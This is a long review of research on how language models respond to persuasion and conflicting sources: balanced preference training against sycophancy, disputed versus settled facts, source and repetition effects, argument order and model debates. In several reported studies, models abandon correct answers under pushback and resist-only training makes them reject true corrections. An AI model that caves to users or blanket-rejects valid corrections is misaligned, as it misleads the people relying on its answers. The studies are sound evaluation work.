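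The balanced 70B model's accuracy also stayed at 73% when a user replied that they didn't think so and asked whether it was sure. The original model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% after the same reply.

Balanced training also reduced the effect of speaking order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the 70B and 8B models discuss each question. The model that answers first is also the first to read its partner's answer, and so the first to come under pressure. With the original models, letting the 70B model go first reduced accuracy by an amount equal to 82% of the difference between their solo scores. After balanced training of the 70B model, the loss was 18% of the difference.

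### Persuasion about safety and knowledge

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Its test, DuET-PD, records the model's answer, then sends the model three messages in a row arguing for a wrong option if the answer was right, or for the right option if it was wrong. Some messages use techniques such as citing evidence, invoking an authority or appealing to fear, while others just repeat the claim.

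They built the training pairs from Llama-3.1-8B's own conversations. For each message, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply that politely refuted the message if it was misleading, or gave thanks and an explanation if it was correct. In one pair, this reply is preferred to the model's original, and in a second, the correct option is preferred when the model next answers the question. The full set, used for Holistic DPO, has 24,486 pairs about resisting misleading messages, 22,722 about yielding to correct ones, and 1,124 that reward a correct first answer. A resist-only version leaves out the yielding pairs.

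| | Safety: correct after misleading messages | Safety: accepts true corrections | Knowledge: correct after misleading messages | Knowledge: accepts true corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.21% | 71.65% | 1.25% | 98.74% |
| Resist only | 89.44% | 1.22% | 34.07% | 14.35% |
| Holistic DPO | 76.54% | 70.33% | 9.93% | 89.44% |

On safety questions, Holistic DPO made the model far more resistant with almost no apparent loss of acceptance. Part of the rise from 4.21% to 76.54% comes from better first answers, since accuracy before any persuasion went from 72% to 89%. Without that improvement, the same resistance would have produced a score of about 62%. The acceptance figures before and after training also cover different questions, because only wrong answers are corrected in the test. The model gave about 132 wrong answers before training and 52 afterwards, and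 the later ones may well have been on harder questions.

More training data made the model more resistant to misleading messages but also less open to correction. With a fifth of the data, it accepted 86% of true corrections on safety questions and was 65% accurate when given misleading messages.

The method helped much less on knowledge questions, where the trained model still abandoned 74% of its correct answers, compared with 14% on safety questions. Tan and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but a plausible one is that the misleading messages on safety questions argue for an unsafe option, so a model that can recognise the safe option can identify those messages as wrong. On the knowledge questions, the model answered only 38% correctly to begin with, so its own answers were a poor guide to whether the other speaker was wrong.

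### When every persuader is wrong

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained six models only to resist persuasion. They used supervised fine-tuning, giving each model 400 examples from conversations in which it had abandoned a correct answer. Each prompt contains the question and a misleading argument. The target reply gives the correct answer, names the persuasion tactic (such as an appeal to authority), and repeats the answer. The examples don't include a rejected reply.

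The table gives robustness, the share of test cases in which the model did not switch from a correct answer to a wrong one over four persuasive messages. The middle column shows the original model's robustness with a system prompt telling it to keep its correct answers.

| Model | Original | With the system prompt | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
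| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning helped three models and barely changed the others, for which the instruction alone worked better. Huang and colleagues suggest that their method for the five open models, which trains only a small set of added weights, may have changed the models too little. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service instead, so differences between it and the open models could come from the training method.

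They checked that the fine-tuned models could still answer questions when nobody argued, but did not test whether the models would accept a true correction. Since the person arguing is wrong in every training example, a model could fit the data perfectly by rejecting all arguments. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% is equally consistent with blanket rejection and with good judgment. The results for the resist-only models in the other two studies make blanket rejection a serious possibility.

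### Where the signal comes from

The training procedure uses an answer key to determine who is right, but the finished model doesn't have the key when a user argues with it. It needs something in the conversation or in its weights that predicts who is right.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for this cue in the balanced Llama-3.1-8B model. They used six features to predict whether it would switch answers, including the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival one, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the rival answer was correct. All six predicted 96.4% of cases, and the two probabilities alone predicted 95.9%. Those two had equal and opposite weights, so the prediction depends mainly on the difference between their logarithms, which is close to what firmness measures. The model kept its answer when it was much more probable than the rival and switched otherwise.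 The researchers did not repeat the analysis on the original model, so it's unclear whether balanced training created this rule or strengthened an existing one.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the labels. Balanced training shows the model both outcomes and rewards the correct one. None of these studies separated the two effects by running the same conversations with the preferred reply chosen at random. Random labels might teach a model to discount what it reads, as inconsistent biographies did in Kim and colleagues' retraining. Ordinary preference data may be worse than random if annotators tend to favour replies that agree with them, because training then rewards sycophancy.

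Even with correct labels, a model that judges arguments by their plausibility is limited by what it already knows. Balanced persuasion data would do little for a model that had absorbed a consistent falsehood, as Krestnikov's did. Such data may help least on questions where the pretraining sources disagreed most, but none of the three persuasion studies sorted its questions by how much the sources disagree.

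## Settled and disputed facts compared in finished models

A finished model has learned some facts that were settled in its training text and others that were disputed, so researchers can compare the two in a natural experiment without training a new model. If contradictory training text makes answers easier to change, a document in the prompt should change more answers about disputed facts than about settled ones. However, the two groups of facts may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

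### Sorting facts by their edit history

*DYNAMICQA* was the first study to make this comparison. It used 2,500 questions about static facts and 2,495 about changing ones, all from an existing trivia collection with questions such as who wrote the screenplay of *The Shining*. The researchers classed a fact as changing if people had edited its entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, more than once.

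Another 694 questions were about disputed facts, for example which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most. To find them, the researchers took articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial and looked for one-word changes that another editor had reverted. They dropped swaps between near-synonyms and edits by anonymous users, which are often vandalism. A language model turned the remaining edits into questions, and human annotators checked them.

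The researchers put the questions to chat versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about 7 billion parameters, first without a passage and then with each of two Wikipedia passages. For static and changing facts, they used one genuine passage and one in which they had replaced the answer with a similar name. For disputed facts, they used the two editors' versions. They counted a case as persuaded if the model switched to the passage's answer, and as stubborn if it repeated its original answer even though the passage contradicted it.

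| | Static | Changing | Disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2: persuaded | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2: stubborn | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral: persuaded | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Mistral: stubborn | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2: persuaded | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2: stubborn | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Passages worked best on static facts in all three models, the opposite of what would be expected if the models held disputed facts less firmly. The gap between static and disputed facts ranged from 15 percentage points in Llama-2 to 2 in Qwen2.

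Among the changing facts, the number of edits predicted resistance better than page views, the measure of popularity. Of the Llama-2 cases classed as either persuaded or stubborn, 87% were persuaded. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of edits lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, and no other factor lowered it by more than 5. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation.

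### Why scattered answers didn't predict persuasion

The researchers expected to see the conflict in the models' answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "five o'clock" and "5 pm" counted as the same answer. Semantic entropy is higher when probability is spread across several meanings, so a model that divides it between five and six should score higher than a model that puts nearly all of it on five.

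The scores did not reliably separate the three kinds of fact. Without a passage, Llama-2 averaged 19.0 on disputed facts and 17.7 on static ones, and Mistral averaged 12.4 and 11.5, but Qwen2 averaged 10.4 on both. Entropy also did not predict how far a passage moved the answer. For Llama-2 on changing facts, the correlation between the two was 0.003.

One likely reason is that models also give varying answers when they don't know a fact. A model that never learned when the pool closes might guess a different hour each time, even though its sources never disagreed. The models knew few of the answers. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, which corrected an error in the original scoring code, reports that their accuracy was 12% to 23% when they were given no passage.

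The formula may also distort the scores. Ten equally weighted answers that all differ in meaning have an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, yet the reported averages run from 10 to 19. The formula averages −log *p* over the groups, where *p* is the total probability of the exact sentences sampled in each group. A long sentence has a tiny probability whatever its meaning, so the scores may reflect length and wording as much as disagreement.

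### What the low persuasion rates may mean

In *DYNAMICQA*, Llama-2 failed to give the answer in the prompt's passage on 15% of static cases and 34% of changing ones, but much of this was probably not resistance. The model kept its original answer in only 6% of static cases and 9% of changing ones. Most of the difference between static and changing cases therefore comes from answers that matched neither the passage nor the original answer, although some of these may be the original answer reworded. Such answers suggest that the model misread the passage or that the question was unclear.

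The altered passages about changing facts also rarely tested the conflict between answers learned in training. If some training texts name one mayor and later texts name the next, the model's competing answers are those two people. The altered passages instead used a similar name chosen by software, which was usually neither of them, and a conflict between two learned answers gives a model no reason to accept a third.

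The disputed questions did use both rival answers, but the scoring can lower their persuaded share. If a model's own answer is always one of the two versions, the passage containing that version can't change it, so the persuaded share can't exceed 50%. Llama-2's 64% is above that limit, so it often gave neither version when asked without a passage, and it may not have stored the dispute at all.

The labels are doubtful too. The annotators who checked the disputed questions scored 0.44 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 2,495 changing facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, and *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* gives the count for static facts as one. The extra edit may be a correction or a synonym rather than a change in the fact, and some of the questions ask about things that can't change, such as who directed a film.

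The models' age is a weaker objection than the choice of facts. When the reproduction ran the same test on Gemma 3 12B, released in 2025, passages persuaded the model on 74% of static facts, 60% of changing ones and 60% of disputed ones. MULAN, the benchmark with the opposite result, classifies a fact as changing based on its type rather than its edit history. Its measure, update success, covers only facts that the model already answers correctly with high confidence. The reproduction applied both measures to both sets of facts, with these results for Llama-2 Chat.

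| | DYNAMICQA: static | DYNAMICQA: changing | MULAN: static | MULAN: changing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuaded by a passage | 72.5% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| Update success | 44.3% | 26.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the result depended on the set of facts, not on the measure. The pattern did not hold for every model. The base version of Llama-2 had almost equal update success on DYNAMICQA's static and changing facts, as did the 1B and 12B Gemma models on MULAN's.

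Model confidence partly explains these results. On MULAN, Llama-2 Chat gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.76 for static facts and 0.62 for changing ones, so the changing facts should be easier to overturn. On DYNAMICQA the averages were 0.60 and 0.61, so confidence gives no reason to expect changing facts to be easier there, but it also doesn't explain why they were so much harder.

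### Less knowledge, more deference

Other research supports the simpler expectation that models defer more when they know less. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compared real subjects with invented ones across 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each subject they measured susceptibility, which is how much the model's answer depends on the sentence placed before the question, averaged over 600 sentences.

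In Pythia-6.9B, invented subjects were significantly more susceptible than real ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each subject appeared near its answer in the real training data instead of relying on a stand-in such as page views. Susceptibility tended to fall as that count rose, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.23.

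In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied how a model's confidence in its own answer affects whether it follows a document that contradicts it. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a supporting document, and altered the answers in the documents by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. Models followed a document less often when its answer was further from their own. The three models with available token probabilities also followed it less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points.

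This effect is weak. At the slopes that Wu and colleagues measured, raising the probability a model gives its stored answer from 60% to 99% would make it follow the document only 4 to 18 percentage points less often. In the earlier Bayesian example, the same rise lowered the probability of a reliable rival claim by 78 points. Confident models were therefore easy to mislead. When GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 61% of the time.

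Claude Opus followed a wrong document over its own correct answer in 31% of cases, about half as often as GPT-4o. Both models accepted about 90% of true corrections, so Claude Opus was better at resisting wrong documents while remaining about as likely to accept right ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy also rose from 62% to 75% when Wu and colleagues used its probabilities to choose between its answers with and without a document. They ranked each answer's probability among other answers given under the same condition and chose whichever ranked higher. The rate at which GPT-4o wrongly followed a document fell from 30% to 11%, while the rate at which it wrongly ignored one rose from 2% to 9%.

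### Can the results be reconciled?

A model can be unsure of the pool's closing time because it has seen very little text about the pool, or because the many texts it has seen disagree with each other. Du and colleagues mainly studied lack of exposure. The news questions in ClashEval are an extreme case, since GPT-4o answered only 9% of them correctly without a document. A heavily edited Wikidata entry is more likely to indicate disagreement.

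A document might affect these two kinds of uncertainty differently. As with the earlier coin tosses, the same odds should be harder to shift when they rest on more evidence, so the model's answer could be harder to change for a closing time that thousands of pages disagree about than for one it has barely seen. Training on so many contradictory pages might also have taught the model to give less weight to claims about the pool.

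Du and colleagues found one pattern that fits this idea. The highest susceptibility scores were lower for subjects with more answers recorded in a knowledge graph. But several answers need not conflict, since a person can have had several employers. Well-documented subjects also tend to have more answers, and the researchers treat the number of answers as a sign of familiarity.

Part of the disagreement between the studies may be an artefact of scoring. As well as counting persuaded cases, *DYNAMICQA* adapted a persuasion score from Du and colleagues that measures how far a passage shifts the whole distribution of answers. If the passage makes the model certain of answer *x*, the original version of the score is

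persuasion = −log *p*₀(*x*),

where *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of *x* beforehand. Convincing a model that the pool closes at six scores 0.9 if it started at 60 to 40 for five o'clock, and 4.6 if it started at 99 to 1. Complete success therefore scores lower on a disputed fact than on a settled one, so a low score doesn't imply resistance.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* more cleanly tests competing answers that a model has stored. It covers 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive replacing another. When a base model had stored both names but preferred the older one, putting a date before the question produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases, although the date gives no evidence about who holds the office. The selection favours this result, since a case qualified only if a dated question had already produced the newer name. Still, the result shows that a small cue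 can be enough when the desired answer is already in the weights.

Knowing when to supply the cue is difficult. A classifier trained on the models' activations did barely better than chance at identifying which questions had such a conflict, scoring 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

The results are therefore compatible, but the first has more support. Less probable answers were easier to overturn across several models and question sets, including Kim and colleagues' biographies. The claim that disagreement in the sources reverses this pattern depends on one dataset with rough labels. A stronger test would compare facts that have the same model confidence and number of mentions in a public corpus, and differ only in how evenly those mentions split between competing answers.

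### Real documents and newer models

Tests that use artificial passages may exaggerate how much models resist text that contradicts them. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. In one example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the correct answer in the document was cholera.

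Across six sets of questions, the three main models repeated their old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B switched to the right answer in 77% of cases on average and to a new wrong answer in 21%. Misreading thus caused far more errors than repeating the old answer did, as seems to have been the case in DYNAMICQA.

Models kept their stored answer more often when it also appeared in the document. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* similarly reports that models readily accept coherent evidence against their stored answer, but tend to favor that answer if the prompt also contains support for it.

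When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a coherent, fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Augenstein, who was senior author on DYNAMICQA, reports from later work on fact-checking that retrieved text rarely conflicts with a model's memory, and that synthetic tests overstate how often models reject what they read. In that work, evidence from fact-checking sites strongly influenced the models, probably because these sites address the claim directly and assertively.

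More recent models also abandon their answers to questions that have more than one defensible answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer under several wordings and rejected the alternative. It then gave the model a passage, with instructions to disregard it and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, gave its original answer 89% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 72% when the passage was implausible, and only 34% when the passage made a plausible case for another answer.

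The passage's believability therefore affected GPT-5.2's answers, even though the model was instructed to ignore the passage. Its consistency across wordings did little to stop a plausible alternative from changing its answers. Sun and colleagues had no matching set of settled questions, so their results don't show whether the dispute itself made the answers easier to change.

### Political disputes

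Political questions often have no agreed answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Tibet and the treatment of workers in the Gulf states. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried adding a brief argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the framing of the question, and translating it.

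In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same under every change tested. An opposing argument changed the stance in 45 combinations (21%). These arguments were only a few words long, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a well-argued case.

A model's fixed stance may come from post-training rather than from agreement among its training sources. DeepSeek, whose developer is Chinese, supported the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every prompt, while most of the other models opposed it.

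The published results allow a rough comparison between more and less contested issues. All nine models took the same side on 11 issues when asked directly, and 29% of those stances changed under at least one of the other prompts. On the other 13 issues, 59% changed. If models tend to disagree where their sources disagree, contested stances were easier to move, but agreement between models is a crude proxy for agreement between sources. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the study used a setting that makes answers vary, and Mistral's stance on 11 of the 24 issues depended on how the direct question was worded.

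Translating the question shifted the models' answers most, among the seven models that could handle it. Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and Alali and colleagues asked about each in both languages. In 37% of cases, the model took opposite sides depending on the language. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

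They suggest that asking in a given language makes the model rely more on text written in that language, and that this text mostly gives the national side's account. The language would then select one of two stored accounts without any argument, as the tourist-guide style did in the earlier pool example. However, the researchers could not inspect the training text. The model might instead infer the user's nationality and side with that country, or the translation might change the question's meaning.

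### Confidence on contested questions

A contested question may have no agreed answer against which to check a model's confidence. Confidence could instead follow the split among sources or the strength of the evidence, and these can differ. For example, most web pages might repeat a health claim that few good studies support. A base model that matches how often claims appear in its training data would follow the web pages rather than the studies.

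There is little evidence that finished models do either. Even on ClashEval's factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 68% confidence and 47% accuracy, while Llama-3 averaged 73% and 23%. These confidence figures are averaged per token, so they overstate the probability of a long answer. In the political study, the only model that didn't take a side when asked directly was o3-mini, on Kashmir, although many of the prompts invited a choice between two named parties.

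*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated test of how models word their answers. An auditing model writes questions on contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and a program counts the hedges in the replies. The auditing model searches for subjects on which significantly more than 33% of the replies contain no hedge.

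The benchmark could expose overconfident wording, and it also covers settled topics, which helps identify models that hedge everything. But its single threshold treats a question that divides experts evenly the same as one on which nine in ten agree. Hedging words are also a poor substitute for probabilities, since a model can write "may" and still give the same answer every time.

Whether a model's confidence tracks the balance of sources is therefore an open question. Researchers could test this with a model whose training text is public, such as Olmo 3, by counting the documents on each side of a dispute and comparing the split with the probabilities the model assigns to each side. They could repeat the comparison on copies saved before and after post-training to see whether post-training preserves the split.

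## Opposing claims in one prompt: sources, repetition and order

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for about 1,500 unambiguous factual questions, and the top results gave conflicting answers to 25% of them. People asked to choose an answer in these cases mostly said they picked the one that most pages supported.

When the same contradictory pages appear in a model's prompt, the disagreement is called an inter-context conflict. The model's answer might depend on who makes each claim, how often the claim appears, how good the arguments are, or which side comes last. Researchers have tested all of these factors in already trained models. None of the tests varies the contradictions in the training data, so they show how models handle contradiction but not what causes that behavior.

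### Who makes the claim

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional subject, such as a person, building or product. The tables were identical except for one value. For example, one gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose one value, and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. Because the subjects were invented, the models had no stored answer to draw on.

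The researchers ran each prompt first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, person or social media user. They defined source preference as the resulting change in an answer's probability, in percentage points. They presented every pair of tables in both orders to avoid counting a general preference for the first or second table as a source preference.

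Overall, the models preferred government agencies as sources, followed by newspapers, then people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. All 13 preferred a table with any named source to one marked as having none.

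The fine-tuning experiments with invented newspapers and shops showed that training can create source preferences. Schuster and colleagues assume that the source preferences they found reflect human judgements in the training text, but they did not test this.

The models rarely declined to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" to prompts without sources, eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% probability, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

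A date may influence models more than a statement about reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that most models handled conflicts better when the prompt indicated which source was newer than when it indicated which was more reliable.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether greater numbers could outweigh a source's standing. They set one government table against a social media claim and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table below gives the average change in source preference across the 13 models.

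| Added to the social media side | Change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same user's table, pasted in again | 30.0 points | Social media |
| An identical table from a second user | 33.9 points | Social media |
| A second user's name above the one table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy of a table from the same user provides no new evidence, yet it had nearly as much effect as a table from a second user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had far less effect. Most of the apparent majority effect therefore came from repeated text. If a user pasted the same tourist guide into a prompt twice, a model might favour the guide's closing time over the one on the town's website.

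Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side had a source, which suggests that source labels still reduced its influence somewhat. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model answered the same prompts without the repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources. In tests that set a government agency against an unsourced claim, with an added instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Further training can evidently reduce susceptibility to repetition without removing source preferences altogether.

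Real documents usually repeat a claim in different words, so exact copies are an extreme case. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when a prompt already contained evidence for both sides, the effect of adding more paraphrases shrank faster than the effect of adding more distinct documents. This held consistently only for Llama-3.1-70B, and in some tests paraphrases influenced smaller models more than distinct documents did. The models recognised that the documents conflicted at least 89.8% of the time, so failing to notice the conflict explains little of their behaviour.

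### Arguments for one side

Arguments, unlike factual tables, contain reasoning. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models arguments for one side of 30 historical, political and religious questions, with three to seven plain one-sentence arguments per question. Cisneros-Velarde took the majority of 50 responses as the model's answer and counted the model as convinced if that answer moved from opposition or neutrality to the arguments' side.

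Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no" and others for "I agree" or "I disagree". The arguments appeared as a block of text or as a dialogue written as if the model had already accepted each one. These are the shares of questions on which each model was convinced.

| Model | Yes/no, block | Yes/no, dialogue | Agree/disagree, block | Agree/disagree, dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 7% | 37% | 53% |
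| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 37% | 43% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 27% | 13% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 3% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 17% | 10% | 40% |

The same arguments convinced gpt-oss-120b on 7% or 53% of questions, depending on the wording and layout. A leading yes-or-no question, of the form "This is bad. Right?", convinced no model, because nearly all the answers were neutral. With 30 questions, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

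To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments about other questions. In one version of the dialogue, the original arguments had convinced Llama 3.3 70B on 37% of questions. The replacements lowered that rate by 33 to 37 percentage points, removing almost the whole effect. The supposed history of saying "I agree" therefore wasn't enough to change the model's answers. This shows that relevance matters, but not that models can tell a good relevant argument from a bad one.

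*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) used 62 propositions from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition, and four models rated their agreement from −2 to 2. Including an argument in the same prompt as the question changed the rating by an average of 0.48 to 1.07 points, depending on the model and the side argued. When the model had already given an answer, the change was 0.53 to 1.44 points.

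These averages ignore the direction of the change, and some answers moved in the opposite direction to the argument. Llama 3.2's mean rating rose from −0.31 without an argument to +0.07 with an argument against the proposition. DeepSeek-R1's ratings changed by 0.55 points on average after a supporting argument, but its mean fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Some of the changes therefore look like instability rather than persuasion.

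Models readily changed their answers on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation, but hardly at all on whether the state should concern itself with consenting adults' private lives. Kaur interprets the shifts as a sign of sycophancy, which is doubtful for the single-prompt test because the prompt didn't present the argument as the user's opinion. Kaur also reports that an argument's strength affected how often models moved toward it.

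### Do two sides cancel out?

*MillStone*, a benchmark by Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov, compares one-sided, three-to-one and balanced sets of arguments on 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four others on the ten where the first five disagreed most. The arguments appeared in random order because *ConflictBank* had found that larger models favour later evidence.

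Stances generally moved in proportion to the share of arguments on each side, but opposing arguments did not always have equal effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments for it, and 93% of the time when given three arguments for and one against. It opposed removal 97% of the time when given only arguments against it, but only 59% of the time when given three against and one for.

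A single argument can have a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 405B criticised the US Affordable Care Act in every response when the prompt contained only arguments against the law, but in 6.7% of responses after the researchers added one argument in favour. In eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted the stance by more than 50 points on at least one issue. The number of arguments on each side doesn't explain shifts this large. The added argument might be unusually strong, or it might match the model's existing stance.

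Balanced arguments can also change a model's behaviour without favouring either side. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83% of responses when the prompt contained no arguments. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones.

Other results suggest that balanced evidence makes a model's existing answer harder to change. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models that had read balanced evidence needed more additional documents to change their answers than models relying only on their stored knowledge. They also changed their answers less often when the confirming part of the balanced evidence came first.

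### The same documents in a different order

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested whether models favor the source they read last, using 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful. They paired each question with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it, and gave the models both pages, in each order. The table gives averages for six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

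| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 |

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, so they favored the earlier page over the later one. Average accuracy in that order was the same as with no pages, and it was 11 points lower when the correct page came second. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The accuracy gap between the two orders ranged from 19 points for Phi-4 to 2 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

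The models' confidence fell less than their accuracy when the pages conflicted. Adding the incorrect page after the correct one lowered accuracy by 9 points and confidence by about 5, compared with reading the correct page alone. Adding it before the correct page lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 6.

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) also found that a small version of Google's Gemma 4 favored the first document. The model was given two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for a project's method. Each pair of words appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the documents and which source recommended which word. This separated the model's preference for a word from its preference for a source, which swapping the documents alone would not have done.

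The first document had an advantage in all ten formats, but the size of that advantage varied fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. A model otherwise split evenly between the two answers would give the first document's answer a probability of 54% to 71%. The advantage was largest when the two documents had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the answer. When both the heading and the text labeled one document an official guideline and the other a team update, the source had about four times as much effect as the position. The test used only 13 pairs of words, all project-management terms.

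Other experiments give conflicting results on which position helps. Models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* tended to favour evidence that came later in the prompt, as did those in Kawada and Kellis's two-message test. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reversed the order of a correct and a conflicting text in six combinations of model and task. The effects had no consistent direction, ranging from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points.

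The same study also tested conflicts between text and images, and the later item consistently had an advantage. Telling the models to trust the image if the two conflicted barely helped, since the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size.

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the effect of order depended on the model and the type of conflict. The effect was generally smaller in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable. Most of these order tests used small open models, so it is unclear how much order affects the leading models of late 2026.

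These position effects can come from the demands of the training task and the design of the network, even without contradictory training text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists, with no conflicting sources. Models favored recent items when the task mostly required recent information. They favored early items when the task drew evenly on the whole list, but only if they processed text strictly from left to right. T5, whose encoder processes the whole input in both directions, did not develop this preference for early items.

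### Speaking first and speaking last

Debates between models are more complicated because a later speaker can read and answer an earlier one. Two studies of them seem to contradict each other about which speaking position is better.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. In each debate, two models took opposite sides and alternated, speaking three times each. A third model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the transcript and picked a winner. The model that spoke second won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

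The second debater can reply to every argument the first one makes, and nobody can rebut its final statement, so it has an advantage in content as well as in speaking order. The format also doesn't fully separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the side each debater defends. Carro and colleagues couldn't swap the speeches, since each one replied to the one before, and the judge tended to pick the same side of a dilemma whoever defended it, with 86% agreement across repeated debates. If the second speaker more often had the side the judge already favoured, that would explain some of its advantage.

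Better arguments did not clearly win either. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the side they had chosen before the experiment. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater had chosen, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Different judges assessed persuasiveness and argument quality, so the results don't show that any one model favors weak arguments.

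The second study, *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), had no outside judge. One stronger model and two copies of a weaker one took turns answering multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 questions. They defined the strong model's influence as the share of cases in which the group adopted its answer, counting only cases where the strong and weak models gave different answers on their own and the group ended up with one of the two.

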